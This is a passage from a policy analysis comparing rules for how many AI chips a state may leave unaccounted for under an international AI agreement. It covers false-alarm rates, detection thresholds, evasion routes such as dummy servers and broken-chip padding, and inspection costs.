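| Proportional to GDP | 100,000 (1%) | 66,700 (3.3%) | 13,300 (6.7%) | 1,700 (0.3%) |
| Square root of stock | 100,000 (1%) | 44,700 (2.2%) | 14,100 (7.1%) | 22,400 (4.5%) |
| 1% of stock, capped at 10,000 | 10,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (0.5%) | 2,000 (1%) | 5,000 (1%) |

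Under the GDP rule, state H may lose only an eighth as many chips as state I, although H has two and a half times as many to track. The result also depends on how statisticians compare economies. China's GDP is about a third smaller than America's at market exchange rates but about 30% larger by purchasing power. If state C resembled China in this respect, switching from exchange rates to purchasing power would raise its tolerance from 66,700 chips to about 130,000.

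Starting the square-root rule from 100,000 gives small states far more slack than either random or systematic error would justify, because it combines the growth pattern of random error with the size of systematic error. The rule looks more scientific because random errors grow with the square root of the stock, but those errors are small. If chips went missing one at a time at a known rate of 1%, an alarm threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would be about 520 chips in L and 73 in I.

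### False alarms and hidden reserves

Suppose the numbers are alarm thresholds for the shortfall left after inspectors subtract expected losses, and that the inspectors' estimate of each state's loss rate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Each cell in the next table gives the chance of an alarm when a state has removed no chips, followed by the smallest removal that inspectors would detect with 95% probability.

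| Rule | L | C | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 42%; 92,000 | 16%; 26,000 | Under 0.1%; 11,600 | Under 0.1%; 14,100 |
| 1% of stock | 2%; 182,000 | 2%; 36,000 | 2%; 3,600 | 2%; 9,100 |
| Proportional to GDP | 2%; 182,000 | Under 0.1%; 83,000 | Under 0.1%; 15,000 | 25%; 5,800 |
| Square root of stock | 2%; 182,000 | Under 0.1%; 61,000 | Under 0.1%; 15,800 | Under 0.1%; 26,500 |
| 1% of stock, capped at 10,000 | 42%; 92,000 | 16%; 26,000 | 2%; 3,600 | 2%; 9,100 |

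The 1% rule gives every honest state the same low risk of a false alarm, but state L could take 50 times as many chips as state I before inspectors were likely to notice. The GDP rule does worse on both false alarms and detection. With four balances a year, state H would have about a 69% chance of at least one false alarm, while state C's threshold would be much higher than the 16,450 that would be enough to keep its false alarms to 5%.

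The flat rule doesn't protect other states equally either. L's records are so uncertain that inspectors could reliably detect only removals of 92,000 chips or more, even with the threshold at 10,000. The cap gives the same results as the flat rule in L and C, and as the 1% rule in I and H. It leaves the least room for hidden chips of the five rules, but it causes frequent alarms in L and C.

Better records in L would help more than any rule change. If L's chips belonged to 100 companies with independent errors, as in an earlier example, a threshold of 10,000 chips would cause false alarms in only 2% of balances, and inspectors could reliably detect the removal of about 18,000 chips.

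If the same numbers are instead permitted allowances, a government could use that many chips in secret without breaking the agreement. A training run of 10^26 operations would take State L a month with 100,000 H100e, State C about six weeks with the 66,700 it gets under the GDP rule, and State I four years with the 2,000 it gets under the 1% rule.

A large stock of smuggled chips would put a state over its tolerance at the first count under any of the five rules. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled into China, which is about a third of C's stock. If C failed to declare that many, its unaccounted chips would be about ten times its tolerance under even the most generous rule. An amnesty for chips declared in the first months would probably matter more to C than the choice of rule.

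### What each rule would reward

A tolerance based on the declared stock rewards governments for declaring chips that don't exist, but a government that gained much this way would probably be caught. C would have to declare a million false chips to raise its allowance by 10,000. A third of its register would then be false, and inspectors who checked eight random entries would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry.

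A government could try to fool the inspectors with dummies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants in the Supermicro smuggling case allegedly set out non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for signs of tampering on the labels. Dummies make sense for hiding the loss of real chips, but they are a very inefficient way to raise a 1% allowance, since a government would need 100 of them to gain one chip.

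Broken chips are a cheaper way for a state to inflate its chip count, and with it its allowance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction, so a 1% allowance would let a state with a million dead H100s keep 10,000 working ones undeclared. An agreement could avoid this by tracking broken chips but excluding them from the allowance calculation. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and destroy them.

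States gain nothing from padding under the flat and GDP rules. But under a flat rule, they get a larger combined allowance if they are counted separately. The 27 members of the European Union would get 270,000 H100e as separate states and 10,000 as a single bloc. If all 193 members of the United Nations used their full flat allowance, they could keep 1.93 million H100e undeclared, nearly a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A 1% allowance would permit only about 200,000 worldwide. The flat rule is stricter for large states but could be looser overall, although most states own too few chips to use their full allowance.

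The square-root rule has a milder version of this problem. If L split into four equal states, each would get 50,000, and the total would double. The 1% and GDP rules give the same total however states are grouped. A cap brings the problem back for large states, since ten states with a million chips each would get 100,000 between them, but a union of the ten would get only 10,000.

Allies could also combine their allowances without moving any chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. To prevent this, an agreement could set a detection goal for each state and for any group of states that cooperate on AI. Negotiators would then have to argue about which states belong to which group.

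Chips hosted abroad could fall under the tolerance of the host state or of the owner's state. If companies from L own 400,000 of the 500,000 chips in H, the 1% rule gives H an allowance of 5,000 when chips are counted by location. If they are counted by owner, H gets 1,000 and L gets the other 4,000. H's government can send police into the building that houses the chips, but the owners have the purchase records. A single large diversion could exceed H's tolerance under any rule. The 111,000 H100e allegedly missing from Megaspeed would be about five times H's largest tolerance in the table and 65 times its smallest.

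Counting by user seems less practical. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Cloud customers come and go, so a register organized by user would change constantly even if no chip moved.

Location is probably the best basis, because inspectors visit places. But it would let L's government hide chips in H, and the shortfall would count against H. Scher and colleagues' draft would require both governments to coordinate with inspectors on the route, custody and receipt of any international shipment. If each chip stayed on the sender's register until the receiver confirmed its arrival, no chip in transit would be missing from both registers.

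### How the tolerances change over time

The results so far are for a single year. Suppose every state's chip stock doubles each year, and the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold. A tolerance of 1% then covers twice as many chips each year, and each chip goes three times as far:

yearly growth in dangerous runs = 2 × 3 = 6

The threefold decline is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. If 100,000 H100e are enough for one dangerous run today, L's tolerance grows as follows, measured in dangerous runs that it could support at once:

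| Rule for L | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of stock | 1 | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Square root of stock | 1 | 4.2 | 18 | 76 |
| Proportional to GDP, with 3% growth | 1 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 30 |
| Flat 10,000, or 1% capped at 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The flat rule lasts longest, but after about two years even 10,000 H100e would be enough for a dangerous run. To keep covering the same danger, a flat detection goal would have to fall to about 3,300 H100e after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. A percentage goal would have to shrink sixfold each year, from 1% to less than 0.005% in three years.

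Faster growth is possible. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grow roughly 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and owners retired few chips, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. With efficiency tripling each year, the number of dangerous runs that a fixed percentage of the stock could support would then grow 7.5-fold a year. If the stock doubled each year and efficiency improved sixfold, as in the estimate by Ho and colleagues, that number would grow 12-fold a year.

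An agreement could also slow both trends. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research on AI algorithms and lets its governing council limit chip production to replacements and modest expansion. If both measures worked, a fixed percentage tolerance would stay about as dangerous as it was at the start.

The reasoning in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* implies that the table exaggerates the danger, because L's hidden 1% would still be the same share of the world's compute if all stocks doubled. But that reasoning supports tying the tolerance to the world's stock rather than to L's.

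There is also little practical reason to raise the tolerance as a state adds chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. The chips most likely to be missing would be those sold before then, and their number would not rise when L doubled its stock.

The procedure for changing a tolerance matters too. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the inspectorate can change the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. If a national tolerance worked the same way, either country could block a reduction in its own. A tolerance that fell each year unless both agreed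 to stop it would avoid this.

### Separating the three kinds of tolerance

Each of the five rules uses one number for several purposes. An agreement could instead set a detection goal, an alarm threshold and a permitted allowance, each on its own basis. The table shows what this might involve in the four states. It assumes a detection goal of 10,000 H100e, a true loss rate of 1%, and the same half-point uncertainty in the first year. The figures for consumer cards use the earlier guess of 10 million H100e worldwide, divided among states by GDP.

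| | L | C | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register entries to check | 3,000 | 600 | 60 | 150 |
| Chips to trace to learn the loss rate | 107,000 | 4,300 | 43 | 270 |
| Alarm threshold in the first year | 82,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 4,100 |
| Allowance for consumer cards, H100e | 2.7 million | 1.8 million | 360,000 | 45,000 |

**A flat detection goal, with more inspection for larger stocks.** Every state has the same goal of 10,000, and inspectors do as much work as they need to meet it. A stock five times as large needs five times as many register checks but 25 times as many traced chips, because inspectors must know its loss rate five times as precisely. At $1,000 a chip, tracing would cost about $107 million in L, $4 million in C, and less than $300,000 each in H and I.

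Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the governing council fund the regular budget, so L and C would pay for inspections in all four states. A yearly fee of $10 per declared H100e would spread the cost more widely, with L paying $100 million, C $20 million, H $5 million and I $2 million. But the fee would give owners a small reason not to declare their chips.

Finding enough inspectors may be harder than finding the money. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but labor-intensive, and would save them for high-risk exports. They suggest dividing the work among the US export-control agency, the exporters and accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. They also describe cheaper checks, in which inspectors ask an owner to return a randomly chosen chip at short notice, or estimate a chip's location from how long it takes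 to respond to trusted servers. The response-time method works poorly on chips that haven't been installed, so it would miss those in a warehouse.

L would object mainly that it has to admit many more inspectors than any other state, which puts its companies' and military's secrets at more risk. The states that negotiated the nuclear model agreement limited how much inspections grow, so that they increase more slowly than the amount of nuclear material.

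The number of chips inspectors must trace would also rise quickly if the detection goal fell by two-thirds each year while stocks doubled. Each year, inspectors would need six times the precision, and so would have to trace 36 times as many chips. In L, that would be 3.9 million chips after one year and more than the entire stock after two. If factory tracking kept new chips out of the calculation, the number to trace would still rise ninefold a year, and after two years it would include nearly all of L's original 10 million chips. Sampling could therefore support a falling goal for only about two years, unless L's loss rate also fell.

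**An alarm threshold that follows measured error but tightens on a schedule.** Each state's threshold depends on how inaccurate its records turn out to be, up to a maximum that falls every year. L could start at 82,000 and, if the maximum halved each year, would reach about 5,100 after four years. By the 3.29 rule, inspectors could then detect a removal of about 10,000 chips. That would meet the detection goal, so the threshold wouldn't need to fall further unless the goal changed.

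The maximum has to be a number of chips. If negotiators wrote it as a percentage and halved it each year, L's threshold would stay at 82,000 as long as its stock kept doubling.

Chip owners would bear most of the cost, because they would have to keep better inventories. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export rules don't generally require buyers to keep inventory logs, but certain approved foreign data centers must keep them and report twice a year. An AI agreement could extend the inventory requirement to every large owner. Even careful record-keepers make big mistakes. Epoch AI's error in counting Oracle's chips added about 5% to its estimate of the world total. A similar mistake in L's register would be 500,000 H100e, six times the first-year threshold. L would need a way to correct documented mistakes without being accused of cheating.

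The main objection is that the threshold would be loosest at the start, when inspectors know least about old chips. In the first year, inspectors balancing L's books could reliably detect only removals of about 164,500 chips or more. A government that planned to cheat would do it then, and the other states would bear the risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bringing chips under monitoring in stages may give states more opportunities to hide them.

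Their timetable suggests that the loose period could be short for most of the stock. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100e from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters could take two years, though the treaty text allows only 120 days for all covered clusters. Most chips are in a few large sites, so L's threshold could fall sharply within months, while small owners were still registering.

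**One rule would let the allowance grow with the economy for consumer cards only.** The agreement would exempt gaming cards in ordinary use, whose number probably rises with GDP, but give data-center chips no similar exemption. Epoch AI's chip counts leave out gaming cards, so negotiators would have to commission their own surveys.

This design would save inspectors from registering millions of households. To catch bulk purchases, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of more than one H100e (about three high-end gaming cards). Retailers would do the paperwork and probably pass the cost on to buyers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that the AI Futures Project's broader controls would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. The same essay says the price of computing power falls 30% a year, so a 3% increase would cancel out about one month of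 that decline. Controls on gaming cards alone might cost buyers even less.

The main objection is that the exemption would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years L's 2.7 million H100e of gaming cards could do what 73 million H100e can do today. Home internet connections are too slow for most current methods of large-scale training, but inspectors would struggle to notice a government program running on cards in thousands of homes. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if algorithms keep improving. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.
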